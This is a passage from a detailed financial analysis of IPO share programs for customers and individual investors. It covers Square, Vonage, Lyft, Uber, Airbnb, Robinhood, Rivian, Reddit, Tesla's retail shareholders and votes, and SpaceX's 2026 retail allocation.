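Macrotrends also says that $1,000 invested at the IPO had become $6,059 by November 2024. That implies a starting price of about $15, but IPO buyers paid $9. At that price, $1,000 would have become about $10,250.

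The market as a whole rose much less. On 4 November 2020, when Square's shares were at around $155, Benzinga's *Here's How Much Investing $1,000 In The 2015 Square IPO Would Be* (2020) compared them with a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund had returned 74.7% since Square's IPO, so $500 invested in it would have grown to about $870, compared with about $8,600 for the same sum in Square.

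Almost all of this gain came after the first year, though, and merchants had to hold their shares through a fall below the offer price to get it. Primack (2015) reported in *Square’s IPO Just Got A Bit Bigger* that the shares had dropped back to between $11 and $12 within days of the IPO. Square didn't disclose in its letter how many merchants had sold by then. The table shows the returns merchants could have earned, which may be far from what most of them earned.

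### What became of LOYAL3

In ordinary trading, LOYAL3 let beginners choose from 70 stocks and buy $10 to $2,500 of one at a time, without commission. In spring 2017 it announced that it would close on 19 May, according to Benzinga's *Discount Brokerage Loyal3 Shutting Down*. Unless customers chose otherwise, their shares would move to FolioFirst, a service that planned to charge $5 a month from August.

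The fee came to $60 a year, which was 12% of a $500 purchase and 60% of a $100 one. Merchants who had bought through a program that advertised no fees now had to pay, sell or find another broker.

FolioFirst's owner took over more than 200,000 accounts, according to Folio Investing (2017). It later transferred its remaining 70,000 individual accounts to Interactive Brokers, a larger firm, according to the personal finance blog Retire Before Dad. Most of LOYAL3's former customers must have left by then. Some of Square's merchants may still own their shares through other brokers, but LOYAL3, which Square chose for its ease of use, closed within two years of the IPO.

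### Friar's part in it

Friar had been Square's chief financial officer since 2012, after working at Salesforce and spending more than a decade at Goldman Sachs. *Square CFO Sarah Friar* (Primack, 2015) is an interview she gave Fortune on the day Square listed. She says she has seen IPOs as a banker, analyst, director and now finance chief, and that the finance chief does the most work. Asked about the low price, she says Square could not "time the market" and that its priority was to put more money on its balance sheet. She talks warmly about the sellers who came to the exchange that morning, including one who had taken a cash advance from Square, but she doesn't mention the share program.

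It is therefore hard to tell how much of the program was Friar's idea. Dorsey was its public face. He appeared in the video, and his foundation sold the shares.

Friar had little to gain personally from a low offer price. Her shares and options amounted to 1.3% of the company. More than half of her options had an exercise price of $10.06, according to The Information, so they were not worth using at the $9 offer price. Employees also had to wait six months to sell, while the merchants could sell at once. The worry that executives will accept a low price to please their friends hardly applies to her or to this program.

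Awesome Capital's report of Friar's April 2026 interview includes no quotes from her about how many merchants bought shares or what the program achieved. Her argument there for including everyone is close to the one in Square's email. The program fell well short of that standard, because more than 99% of Square's active merchants did not get shares through it.

### Whether it made merchants more loyal

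There seems to be no public evidence that the program changed how merchants behaved. In its March 2016 letter, Square said it was "thrilled" that the buyers were now owners and invited them to ask questions on its earnings call. It did not report whether they stayed with Square longer or processed more payments than other merchants.

Square's overall growth can't settle the matter, because the buyers were too few to affect it much. The value of the card payments Square processed grew by 47% in the quarter of the IPO, compared with 50% for the whole of 2015. If all 14,000 buyers were of average size and doubled their sales through Square, the total would rise by only about 0.7%.

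Square was already earning more from its existing merchants before the program began. In the year before the October prospectus, its revenue after transaction costs from each group of these merchants grew by more than 10% on average, even allowing for those who left. A merchant who bought shares and then processed 10% more payments the next year might have done so anyway.

Comparing buyers with non-buyers would also be misleading, because the merchants who bought were probably keener on Square to begin with, or doing well enough to have money to invest. If the reserve ran out, a better comparison would be between merchants who enrolled just in time and those who were just too late, since the two groups should have been much alike apart from the shares. Square could probably have made this comparison, because it had every merchant's payment records and had given each invitation its own code.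 It does not appear to have published any such result.

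## How other companies' offers to customers turned out

Square's merchants bought at a low price just before the shares jumped. Vonage, an internet telephone company, had sold shares to its customers nine years earlier, and the price fell right afterward. Customers did not pay for about a quarter of the shares reserved for them, and the buyers' complaints went to court.

Since then Lyft, Uber, Airbnb, Robinhood, Rivian and Reddit have all sold IPO shares to their workers, customers or users. Some of these buyers doubled their money in a day, while others lost most of it within a year.

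### Whom Vonage invited

Vonage reserved 4.219 million of its 31.25 million IPO shares for customers, according to its 2006 quarterly report to the SEC (*Form 10-Q*). That was 13.5% of the offering, well above the customary 5%. Customers qualified if they were US citizens living in the US, had opened an account by 15 December 2005 and had kept it in good standing until 1 February 2006, according to Converge Digest's *Vonage offers IPO shares to US customers*.

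Tech Monitor reported that each customer could buy between 100 and 5,000 shares. At the offer price of $17, the smallest order cost $1,700, or 17 times Square's minimum.

Light Reading's *Vonage Class Action* estimates that between 5,000 and 10,000 customers bought shares. If that is right, they spent an average of about $7,200 to $14,300 each. The lower average is more likely, because FINRA later found that customers had opened more than 11,000 brokerage accounts to take part. Vonage had about 1.6 million subscriber lines, so the program reached roughly the same small percentage of customers as Square's, but the average buyer invested at least seven times as much.

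An analyst told Tech Monitor that Vonage probably offered shares to its customers because it wanted loyal, long-term investors. Customers who later sued alleged that it had turned to them because institutions weren't interested. The investment blogger Eddy Elfenbein (2007), in *Bon Voyonage*, quotes his own remark from before the IPO that the offering was oversubscribed, which counts against the customers' allegation. He also predicted that the price would plunge.

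### Why some customers refused to pay

Vonage's shares fell almost 13% on their first day, 24 May 2006, closing at $14.85. Thomson Financial ranked the IPO as the worst since July 2004, according to Light Reading's *Vonage Gets a Haircut* (2006). By 17 August the price was $6.54, and by the following March the shares had lost about 80% of their value, according to Elfenbein. A customer who bought the minimum of 100 shares for $1,700 had $1,485 after one day, $654 after three months and about $340 after ten months.

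Analysts offered several explanations, according to PE Week's *Vonage VCs have no reason to panic*. Vonage had never made a profit, it spent heavily to win each customer, and cable companies were starting to sell telephone service in bundles. Some analysts thought the offer price had been too high.

Customers did not have to pay until 30 May, according to Next TV's *Vonage Faces More Woes After IPO*. By then, they owed $17 a share for stock trading at around $12. Some refused to pay, complaining that they had learned how many shares they were getting only after the price had started to fall.

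Some of the customers who refused to pay had a good case. An outside company ran the website that told customers about their allocations, and FINRA found that an employee of that company had disabled a server while the allocation program was running. As a result, some customers received messages saying they had no shares when they did. They learned the truth several days later and still owed the full $17. Others may have received the right message but regretted the purchase. It is unclear how many of those who refused belonged to each group.

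Vonage added to the confusion by hinting that it might buy back shares that customers had not paid for. It then said in a statement, quoted in Fierce Network's *Vonage won't repurchase shares from customers*, that customers were obliged to pay and that it was "not offering to repurchase" anything from them.

Customers in Vonage's program, which was meant to build goodwill, failed to pay for 1.054 million shares. Vonage had promised to cover the underwriters' losses if this happened, so it had to take the shares itself. The shares would have brought in $17.9 million at the offer price but were now worth only $11.7 million. Vonage also expected to pay the underwriters the $6.2 million difference and then pursue the customers for it.

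Vonage would have had far fewer unpaid orders if customers had been required to fund their accounts before the company set the share price, as they are at E\*TRADE. The customers would still have lost money, but they would have had fewer grounds for a dispute with Vonage.

### The lawsuits and the fines

Investors and customers filed 17 lawsuits, which a federal court in New Jersey combined into one. In April 2009, Judge Freda Wolfson ruled on which claims in the combined case, *In re Vonage Initial Public Offering (IPO) Securities Litigation*, could go ahead.

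Investors generally alleged that the prospectus had misled them about faults in the fax service, patent disputes and how many customers were leaving. Wolfson dismissed these claims but let the investors revise those about faxes and patents.

The customers had a separate claim about how Vonage had invited them. On 8 May 2006 Vonage had sent them an email and a recorded voicemail about the offer. The email was supposed to link to the prospectus, but the SEC's staff found that the link led to the SEC's website instead. Vonage replied that customers had to open the prospectus on its IPO website before they could take part. Wolfson found the claim arguable and let it proceed, but did not decide whether the email was lawful.

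Vonage also argued that it had warned customers about the problem on 22 May, while they could still withdraw. Their orders became binding the next day. Wolfson noted that customers might have had only minutes to read the warning and cancel, depending on when Vonage sent it and when the website failed.

Buyers can demand their money back after an unlawful offer. Customers had paid for about 3.2 million shares, and if they had all returned them at the August price of $6.54, Vonage would have lost about $33 million. The two sides agreed to settle for $3.6 million, according to *Vonage IPO MDL Plaintiffs Seek Approval Of $3.6M Deal* (James, 2009). Wolfson granted the motion for settlement that December, according to the court order published on Justia (2009). The settlement was less than 1% of the $531 million that investors had paid in the IPO.

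In 2009 FINRA separately fined Citigroup, UBS and Deutsche Bank a total of $425,000 for failing to supervise the outside company. It also ordered them to pay up to $420,000, an average of at most about $900 each, to 469 customers who had received the wrong message, bought shares at $17 and lost money. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges.

### Whether Vonage's customers left

In CNNMoney's *Vonage IPO disconnects users from wallets* (2006), the former internet analyst Henry Blodget predicted that if the shares kept falling, customers who loved the service would feel "nothing but bile toward the company". He concluded that a company selling shares to its customers should pray for a first-day rise.

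The shares kept falling, but there is little sign that customers left because of it. The percentage of customers who cancelled each month rose from 2.1% in the first quarter of 2006 to 2.3% in the second, according to Vonage's registration statement of August 2006. Vonage blamed the increase on not hiring enough customer service staff. It was still growing quickly and had over 1.9 million lines by August.

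The buyers may have been furious, but as with Square, there were too few of them for their loyalty to show up in the company's results. About 101,000 customers left in the second quarter, so even if all 10,000 buyers had been among them, they would have made up only a tenth of the total. Vonage did tell investors that "the events surrounding our IPO" might make it harder to raise money by selling shares again.

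### The later programs

The table compares Vonage and Square with the six later companies. Returns are measured from the offer price, and the one-year figures for the later companies are approximate.

| Company and IPO date | Who could buy | Part of the IPO reserved | First-day return | Return after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vonage, May 2006 | US customers | 13.5% | −13% | −80% (ten months) |
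| Square, November 2015 | Merchants and Square Cash customers | 5% | +45% | +35% |
| Lyft, March 2019 | Drivers | — | +9% | −60% |
| Uber, May 2019 | Drivers | 3% | −8% | −25% |
| Airbnb, December 2020 | US hosts | 7% | +113% | +150% |
| Robinhood, July 2021 | Its brokerage customers | 20% to 35% | −8% | −75% |
| Rivian, November 2021 | US customers who had ordered a vehicle, and others | Up to 7% | +29% | −60% |
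| Reddit, March 2024 | Users and moderators, and others | Up to 8% | +48% | +200% |

Lyft and Uber drivers are generally contractors, and SEC Rule 701 did not allow contractors of this kind to receive shares as employees do, according to *Airbnb plans stock market splash in 2020*, a discussion on Airbnb's forum for hosts. The two ride-hailing companies got around this with directed shares, which let drivers buy stock in the IPOs, but drivers had to pay for something that employees received as part of their wages.

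Both companies softened this by giving long-serving drivers cash bonuses, which they could spend on shares or keep. According to the forum discussion, Uber paid over $300 million in bonuses and set aside 5.4 million shares for drivers.

After a year, Lyft and Uber drivers who had kept their bonuses in cash were better off than those who had bought shares. A Lyft driver who put a $1,000 bonus into shares had about $1,090 at the end of the first day but about $400 a year later, when the pandemic had stopped most people from travelling. Uber's shares fell on their first day and were still below the offer price a year later. Drivers who bought shares were also more exposed than most investors, because the slump that cut the value of their shares also cut their earnings from driving.

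Airbnb's hosts did far better, though the pandemic had hit their business as well. The company reserved $238 million of stock for them, and they more than doubled their money within hours, according to Hu and Lee in *Airbnb hosts see windfall in just few hours from wild listing-day gains*. If hosts bought all the reserved shares, their combined gain by the close was about $270 million, compared with about $5.5 million for Square's merchants on the same basis.

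Most Airbnb hosts could not take part. Only US hosts who had been active in the previous two years qualified, and 86% of Airbnb's 4 million hosts were abroad, according to The Real Deal's *Airbnb is offering hosts company shares but millions may miss out* (2020). That left at most 560,000 eligible hosts. But the reserve came to at least $425 per eligible host, compared with about $6 per active Square merchant, so Airbnb could have given a meaningful number of shares to a much larger proportion of the people it invited than Square could.

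Unlike the other companies, Robinhood sold IPO shares to its customers through its own app. The buyers were customers of the company going public, as in a directed share program, but anyone could become a customer by opening an account. This makes the sale closer to a retail allocation and helps explain why it was so much larger than the others. The shares fell on the first day and lost about three quarters of their value within a year.

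Rivian, which makes electric trucks, offered shares to people who had ordered a vehicle. The shares rose 29% on their first day, but a year later they were worth less than half the offer price. In 2022, investors had turned against fast-growing, unprofitable companies like Rivian.

Reddit, a site where people post and discuss links, had a harder time deciding whom to invite, because its users are mostly anonymous and pay nothing. It ranked them by how much they had contributed. It first invited users with at least 200,000 "karma", the points people earn when others vote for their posts, and moderators who had taken at least 5,000 actions, according to InvestorPlace. Reddit reserved up to 1.76 million shares, but directors and the friends and family of staff could buy from the same pool, and KQED pointed out that it was unclear how many would go to users.

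Users who bought Reddit's reserved shares had no lock-up, and KQED reported a worry that they would sell at once and push the price down. An expert told Fortune (2024) that if the price fell before they sold, Reddit "could generate animosity" among its most loyal users. Instead, the shares rose 48% from their offer price of $34 on the first day, and by 17 May they were at $62.04, according to Reddit (2024). Users may well have sold on the first morning, but the reserve was only 8% of the offering, and other investors were keen to buy.

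### What separated the good results from the bad

The percentage of an IPO reserved for these buyers does not explain much of the difference in their returns. Airbnb, Rivian and Reddit reserved similar percentages, yet Rivian's buyers lost more than half their money in a year while the others' buyers more than doubled theirs. Whether the buyers were customers, workers or users does not seem to matter either.

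The offer price made a large difference to first-day returns. Square's shares jumped after it cut its price to $9. Vonage sold at $17, the middle of its $16–$18 range, although it had lost $261 million the year before on revenue of $269 million. Airbnb raised its range from $44–$50 to $56–$60 and then charged $68, according to Fortune (2020). Its shares closed at about $145, so its hosts gained because Airbnb had set the price far too low. By selling 50 million shares at $68, Airbnb gave up about $3.8 billion, and only about 7% of that went to hosts.

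After the first day, buyers' results depended mostly on the business and the market. Five of the eight IPOs in the table rose on the first day, but only three were above the offer price a year later. Lyft's and Rivian's buyers could have made a profit by selling immediately, but companies hope their customers will stay on as long-term shareholders, which means taking a risk that the company can't control.

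These eight cases don't show whether selling shares to customers helps or harms a company. They are too few, and they are well known partly because their results were dramatic. The companies also went public in very different markets. Most importantly, the returns measure how the buyers did as investors, but the companies wanted to know whether those customers would stay, spend more or speak well of the company.

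The cases are more useful for testing proposals to protect customers. After Vonage's IPO, Ann Sherman, an IPO expert then at Notre Dame, suggested giving individuals no allocation if institutional demand is weak (Taulli 2006, *Vonage*). This rule directly addresses the winner's curse. If institutional demand for Vonage was weak, as the customers who sued claimed, the rule would have spared them an 80% loss.

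But the same rule might have kept Square's merchants from making a 45% gain, because weak demand was probably why Square had cut its price. Investors who don't want shares at $12 may want them at $9, so a better version of Sherman's rule would cancel the customers' allocation only if institutions still didn't want the shares after the company had a chance to lower the price.

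## How Tesla came to have so many individual shareholders

Tesla also invited customers to buy shares in its IPO, in June 2010. But the offer was far too small to explain why individuals now own more than a third of the company. They bought most of their shares on the stock exchange in the years that followed.

### The 2010 IPO

When Tesla went public, it had never made a profit, and the only model it sold was the Roadster, an electric sports car that cost $109,000. By the end of March 2010 it had sold 1,063 of them.

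The day before trading began, the underwriters had set aside up to 1,280,000 of the 13.3 million IPO shares, or 9.6%, according to Tesla's *Amendment No. 7 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2010). These shares were for directors, employees, employees' friends and family, business associates and anyone who had taken delivery of a Roadster. In a filing three days earlier, Tesla had put the number at 1,064,000.

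As a percentage of the IPO, this reserve was nearly twice Square's, and Tesla had far fewer customers to share it. If Roadster owners had received only a tenth of it, they would have had about 120 shares each, worth around $2,000, while Square's reserve came to about $6 per active merchant. But Roadster owners could pay $109,000 for a sports car, so they were not the kind of investors usually excluded from IPOs.

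Employees who bought reserved shares could not sell them for 180 days. Toyota, which bought $50 million of stock in a concurrent private placement, accepted the same lock-up, according to Tesla's *Issuer Free Writing Prospectus* (2010). Tesla mentioned no such restriction for Roadster owners.

Tesla priced its IPO at $17 a share, a dollar above the top of the published range, according to Renaissance Capital's *Tesla Motors prices IPO at $17.00, above the range* (2010). Elon Musk told reporters that even at that price there was "massive, overwhelming demand", in a story carried by the San Mateo Daily Journal. The shares closed at $23.89 on their first day, up 41%, according to Physics Today's *Tesla Motors IPO raises $226.1 million, stock surges 41 percent* (2010).

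A Roadster owner who paid $1,700 for 100 shares therefore held stock worth $2,389 that evening. Tesla split its shares five for one in 2020 and three for one in 2022, which turned those 100 shares into 1,500. At the end of March 2026 the price was $371.75, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Tesla, Inc*, so the 1,500 shares were worth about $558,000.

Adjusted for the splits, the whole reserve equals 19.2 million of today's shares, or 0.5% of the 3.76 billion outstanding. The entire IPO equals about 5%. Even if individuals had bought every IPO share and kept them all, those shares would make up only about a seventh of what individuals own now.

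### Buying on the exchange

Individuals buying on the exchange can increase their stake as a group only if someone else sells to them. The sellers might be early investors whose lock-up has ended, funds taking a profit, employees selling shares they received as pay, or the company itself issuing new shares.

Individuals spent a record $17 billion on Tesla shares in 2022 and another $13.6 billion in the first two months of 2023, according to Fortune (2023), citing Vanda Research, which tracks their trading. The share price fell roughly 65% in 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that individuals bought at a record pace that December while Musk and some institutions were selling.

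Individuals bought again in March 2025, when the shares were once more falling steeply. They bought more than they sold for 13 trading days in a row. Their net purchases totaled $8 billion, according to JPMorgan data in Fortune (2025), which is about 35 times what the IPO raised.

These buyers paid the market price, so their results depended on when they bought. Someone who bought one share in June 2020 for $959.74, the price given by BNN Bloomberg (2020), had 15 shares after the splits, worth about $5,600 by March 2026. Someone who bought at the November 2021 peak, around $410 adjusted for the splits, was still down about 9%.

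### How much of Tesla individuals own

Nobody counts individual shareholders directly, because most hold their shares through brokers. US investment managers with more than $100 million in listed stocks must report their holdings to the SEC every quarter on Form 13F, and directors, executives and very large shareholders must also report theirs. Data sites usually estimate individual ownership by adding up these holdings and assuming that individuals own the rest.

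TickerGate's *Tesla Ownership* puts institutional ownership at 48.98% and insider ownership at 12.88%, which leaves 38.14% for individuals. Other estimates differ considerably, mostly because of how they classify Musk's shares.

Subtracting the shares held by institutions and Musk from Tesla's total leaves about 45% for individuals in September 2025. PortfolioSavvy gives the total as 3.53 billion shares. Institutions reported 1.54 billion that September, and Musk owned about 413 million, according to Stock Unlock. TipRanks lists an insider with 715 million, who can only be Musk, but that figure almost certainly includes about 300 million shares that he had options to buy under his 2018 pay award and had not yet bought. Using 715 million would reduce the individuals' portion to 36%, which is a mistake because the option shares did not yet exist and were not part of the total.

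The estimates also use different denominators. *Tesla, the Stock of the Masses* (Root, 2025) cites a Bloomberg figure of about 41% of the stock available for trading, which excludes insiders' holdings. If insiders own about 13% of the company, Bloomberg's figure equals roughly 36% of all shares, slightly less than TickerGate's.

| Estimate | Institutions | Insiders | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
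| TickerGate | 49% | 13% | 38% |
| TipRanks | 51% | 13% | 36% |
| Bloomberg, via Root, converted to all shares | — | 13% (assumed) | 36% |
| PortfolioSavvy's totals, with Musk at 413 million shares | 44% | 12% | 45% |
| PortfolioSavvy's totals, with Musk at 715 million shares | 44% | 20% | 36% |

TipRanks gives a second breakdown on the same page, in which institutions own 24.49%, while individuals and public companies own 26.34%. These add up to 50.83%, its first figure for institutions alone. The site has probably split the institutions into two groups and mislabelled one of them.

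Even with correct inputs, subtraction misclassifies some shareholders. It counts some foreign investors, and small funds that don't have to file, as individuals, and it counts a saver who owns Tesla through a Vanguard index fund as part of an institution. A figure in the high thirties is reasonable, but the method isn't precise enough to justify decimal places.

Brokerage data doesn't show what percentage of Tesla individuals own. Vanda and JPMorgan estimate what individuals buy and sell, not what they hold. Robinhood ranks stocks by popularity with its own customers, and Tesla has slipped to second place behind the chipmaker Nvidia, according to an article carried by Webull. That ranking doesn't show how much of Tesla those customers own. Published voting results don't help either, because they combine individuals' votes with everyone else's.

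### Whether Tesla is unusual

By TickerGate's method, individuals own an average of 25.61% of companies in Tesla's sector, which covers makers and sellers of non-essential consumer goods. They own a much larger share of Tesla, but still less than the 58.70% average for the site's list of electric car stocks, which includes many of Tesla's younger rivals.

Institutions own just under 49% of Tesla, compared with 60% to 70% or more of other technology giants such as Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, according to Quartz.

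This makes Tesla look more unusual than it is, because Musk's own stake accounts for part of the gap. If institutions own 65% of a company whose insiders own almost nothing, individuals own about 35% of it, not far below the 38% they own of Tesla. A fairer comparison leaves insiders out. Individuals hold about 44% of Tesla's remaining shares, compared with perhaps 30% to 40% at the other companies. Tesla's percentage is still higher, but not by enough to make it a different kind of company.

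### Why individuals bought

Tesla came to have so many individual shareholders partly because individual investors were enthusiastic about the company and partly because institutions were reluctant to buy its stock. Quartz reports that traditional asset managers were wary of Musk's volatility, the high share price and the company's governance. By early 2021 they held only around 40% to 45% of Tesla's shares, which left more for individuals to own.

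Enthusiasm for the cars is the explanation that would matter most to a company with a popular product. Tesla certainly had keen customers early on. Before the IPO, about 2,200 people had paid a refundable deposit of at least $5,000 for the Model S, a car it did not expect to build in volume until 2012. But in March 2025, when individuals were buying so heavily, Tesla's sales were plunging around the world. Whatever drew those investors, it was not the current popularity of the product. (Research on whether people invest in brands they use comes later.)

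Fortune's report credited the buying in March 2025 to Musk's fans, who follow his posts on X and discuss the company at length in online forums. This is plausible, but JPMorgan's data don't show why people traded, and some of the buyers may have thought the price had fallen too far. Not all individual shareholders admire Musk. One who represented 47,000 shares asked what the board was doing to "distance Tesla from the private actions of its CEO", according to Fortune (2025).

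Trading apps made it cheap and easy to buy a few shares, which probably increased individuals' ownership of many companies. But that doesn't explain why people chose Tesla, since the same apps offered thousands of other stocks.

The share splits are an even weaker explanation. A split lowers the price of one share without changing what anyone's investment is worth, so it helps people who can afford $200 but not $1,000. But by 2020 many brokers already sold fractions of a share, as LOYAL3 had done for Square's merchants in 2015. Individuals bought record amounts in the months after the 2022 split, but the share price was also collapsing then, so it is hard to tell how much of the buying was due to the split.

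Tesla also lets shareholders post questions for its earnings calls on a platform called Say. This can't have attracted many new investors, because only shareholders can take part, but it may have encouraged some to stay. Its value depends on the answers, and in July 2025 Tesla's executives did not address individual shareholders' questions about Musk's political activity and its effect on the company.

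None of these explanations has much direct evidence behind it, and the rise in Tesla's share price is at least as plausible as any of them. The stock went from $17 to almost $960 in ten years. A rise that large attracts a lot of publicity and gives early buyers good reason to tell their friends.

### The votes on Musk's pay

Individual shareholders became politically important to Tesla in 2024, when it asked shareholders to ratify the pay award they had approved for Musk in 2018. A Delaware judge had voided the award in January. Before the vote, 5,821 individual shareholders signed a letter of support within four days, according to Teslarati. Together they owned 23.3 million shares, less than 1% of the company. Those shares were worth over $4 billion, or roughly $700,000 per person, which most people would not call a small investment.

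Shareholders ratified the award that June and agreed to move Tesla's legal home from Delaware to Texas (Tesla, 2024). According to a commentary defending the votes (Fortune, 2026), support for the 2018 award exceeded 75% each of the three times shareholders affirmed it. An appeal court has since overturned the judge's ruling.

In November 2025 shareholders voted on a much larger award. It would give Musk 12 blocks of shares, each equal to 1% of the company, if Tesla met certain targets, according to Manifest's *Tesla Trillion* (2025). The whole award could be worth almost $1 trillion. ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise institutions on voting, both opposed it. Glass Lewis (2025) called it "excessively dilutive", meaning that it would shrink other shareholders' stakes too much. Shareholders approved the award with about 76% of the votes.

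Musk and other insiders cast some of those votes. In a newsletter quoted in *Tesla’s Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (2025), Andrew Droste recalculated the results without the insiders' votes. Support for two related pay proposals was then just over 69%, rather than just over 78%. A similar adjustment suggests that about two thirds of the votes not cast by insiders backed Musk's award.

Whether individuals decided the result depends on how many of them voted. Turnout is generally only about 30% among individual investors, compared with 77% among institutions, according to *SEC批准特斯拉自动投票计划 活动人士担忧* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. If Tesla's individual and institutional shareholders voted at those rates and all the insiders voted, individuals would have cast only about 18% of the votes despite owning 38% of the shares.

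In that case the institutions must have supported the award too. Leaving insiders out, individuals would have cast about 23% of the votes, so even if they all backed Musk, more than half of the institutions' votes would also have had to be in favor for the total to reach two thirds. If Tesla's individual shareholders turned out at twice the usual rate, institutions could have voted narrowly against the award and the total would have been the same. Tesla did try to get them to vote, spending over $2 million on this at its last two annual meetings before the autumn of 2026. But small shareholders could have overruled the institutions, as is popularly believed, only if their turnout was unusually high.

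### Votes that follow the board

Tesla has since found a cheaper way to collect individual shareholders' votes. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board* that the SEC's staff cleared a program on 29 September 2026 that lets individuals give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. The instruction applies at every meeting until the shareholder cancels it. Shareholders can exclude mergers and contested board elections, and they can override any particular vote. They can't give a standing instruction to vote against the board.

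The oil company ExxonMobil had already obtained approval for a similar program. It had shown the SEC that many of its individual shareholders didn't vote and that those who did tended to side with the board, according to *Applying A Retail Voting Program in Practice*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

The case for these programs is that people with a few shares rarely think it worth the time to read a proxy statement, the document that sets out what shareholders will vote on, so their views go uncounted. The shareholder activist James McRitchie objects that Tesla's version plainly favours management. He would rather let people choose priorities, such as limits on executive pay. His objection is strong, because people who enrol give the board their votes on proposals that nobody has written yet, and Tesla submits those votes before shareholders have received the proxy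 statement.

The votes could soon matter a great deal because Tesla and SpaceX are discussing a merger, which would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). A share whose owner doesn't vote therefore counts against the deal. Insiders and individuals together own 51% of Tesla, by TickerGate's figures, so the board could in theory win without any institution's support, but only if nearly every individual voted in favor.

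### Volatility and the cost of raising money

It is unclear whether Tesla's share price would have been steadier with fewer individual shareholders, whom people often blame for wild swings in share prices. The shares lost about 65% in 2022 and then gained more than 60% in the first two months of 2023. In the falls of 2022 and March 2025, individuals were buying while others sold, which should have softened the drop, but their buying may also have helped to push the price up in early 2023. Their effect is hard to separate from the effects of Musk's behaviour, interest rates and the car market, which were all changing too.

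When its share price is high, a company can raise the same money by selling a smaller part of itself. In the IPO Tesla sold 11.9 million new shares for about $202 million. In February 2020, before either split, it sold 2.65 million shares at $767 each, according to Tesla's *Prospectus Supplement to Prospectus dated May 1, 2019* (2020). It raised ten times as much money with less than a quarter as many shares. Later that year Tesla arranged to sell up to $5 billion more in stock.

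It is plausible but unproven that Tesla's individual shareholders helped it raise capital cheaply. After one set of weak quarterly results, Tesla traded at 182 times its estimated earnings, while the average for eight other companies worth over $1 trillion was about 30, according to Root in *Review & Preview*. Individual investors who love a company may well accept a price that funds would refuse. But institutions owned nearly half of Tesla and were paying the same price, and a high price can also reflect real hopes of growth.

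### What another company could copy

Tesla's IPO offer to Roadster owners resembled Square's later offer to its customers, but it went to far fewer and much richer people. Friar is unlikely to have had it in mind. Tesla is better known for shareholders who buy when the price falls and vote with the board, and any finance chief would want shareholders like that.

It is less clear that Tesla's individual shareholders are loyal. Individuals as a group can buy more shares than they sell even while many of them leave and others replace them. Those who stayed for the first decade also made enormous gains, which gave them a reason to be patient that Vonage's customers, who lost most of their money within a year, did not have.

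Tesla also fits poorly with Friar's argument that everyone should partake. Anyone with a brokerage account could buy its shares, but almost all of these buyers paid the market price, and the earlier gains went to the people who sold to them. Reserving IPO shares for individuals can let them buy at the offer price, as it did for a few Roadster owners, but it can't ensure that the shares will rise as Tesla's did over the next ten years.

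## SpaceX's retail allocation: what was planned and what was sold

Most of Tesla's individual shareholders paid the market price, often years after its IPO. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, offered individuals a large block of shares at the IPO price. They bought about 20% of the shares sold in its June 2026 IPO, for at least $15 billion. That was a third less than SpaceX had first planned to sell them. By December, those who still held their shares had a small loss.

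### How 30% became 20%

The early figures came from unnamed people close to the deal. The Information reported that individuals might get more than 20% of the shares. In late March Reuters put the figure at up to 30%, in a story The Standard published as *Musk rewrites IPO playbook with large slice of SpaceX stock*. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, had told the banks about the plan, but Reuters' sources warned that it could change.

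SpaceX hoped that individual investors would help steady the share price, because it thought people who had followed Musk for years would be less likely to sell as soon as trading began. Johnsen also presented the allocation as a reward. In April he told the banks that individuals had been "incredibly supportive of us and of Elon" and would be "a bigger part than any IPO in history", according to RTÉ's *SpaceX lays out IPO details, targets early June roadshow, sources say*. SpaceX planned to host 1,500 individual investors at an event on 11 June.

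SpaceX was selling only about 5% of the company, and it planned to allocate up to 30% of the shares on sale to retail investors. RTÉ's article wrongly describes the plan as up to 30% "of the company's shares".

By 8 June the expected retail share had shrunk to at most 25%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Axios' *Elon Musk's market magic* (2026). On 11 June, the day before trading began, CNBC reported in *SpaceX cuts retail IPO allocation to low 20% range, source says* that the share would be in the low 20% range. The final breakdown was 20% to individuals, 10% to hedge funds and 70% to institutions with a longer-term strategy, according to a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg.

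SpaceX does not appear to have explained the cut. *SpaceX Trims Retail Slice of Record $75B IPO* (Liyanage, 2026) attributes it to strong demand from institutions. That demand was real, but individuals also wanted far more shares than they got, so it doesn't fully explain the decision. By 10 June investors had ordered more than four times the shares available, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Is Said to Be More Than Four Times Oversubscribed* (2026). That comes to over $300 billion. Individuals alone ordered more than $100 billion, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX investors at US retail brokers got at least one IPO share* (2026).

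If both totals were only slightly above those round numbers, individuals placed about a third of the orders. Allocating shares in proportion to orders would then have given them roughly the 30% originally planned. The estimate is rough, since investors who expect a cut often ask for more than they want. But it suggests that SpaceX and its banks could have kept to the plan and chose to favour institutions instead.

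CNBC's 20% figure covered private-bank clients as well as customers of online brokers, so not all of those shares went to people with modest savings. SpaceX had assigned Bank of America to sell to wealthy individuals and family offices in the United States, and UBS to do the same abroad. The portion of the retail allocation that went to their clients is not public.

The result fell short of Johnsen's promise if he meant a percentage, because Gemini had set aside 30% of its IPO for individuals the year before, and Robinhood 20% to 35% in 2021. In dollars, SpaceX's allocation was worth more than half of the $29 billion that Saudi Aramco raised from all investors in its 2019 IPO, previously the largest on record.

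### What SpaceX sold

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for $75 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The underwriters then used their over-allotment option in full to buy another 83,333,333 shares, bringing the total to 638,888,888, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

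At $135 each, those shares come to $86.25 billion, but SpaceX reported gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion. It had probably subtracted the banks' fee, which was $500 million, or 90 cents on each of the original shares, according to the final prospectus as quoted in orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). The banks earned no fee on the over-allotment shares.

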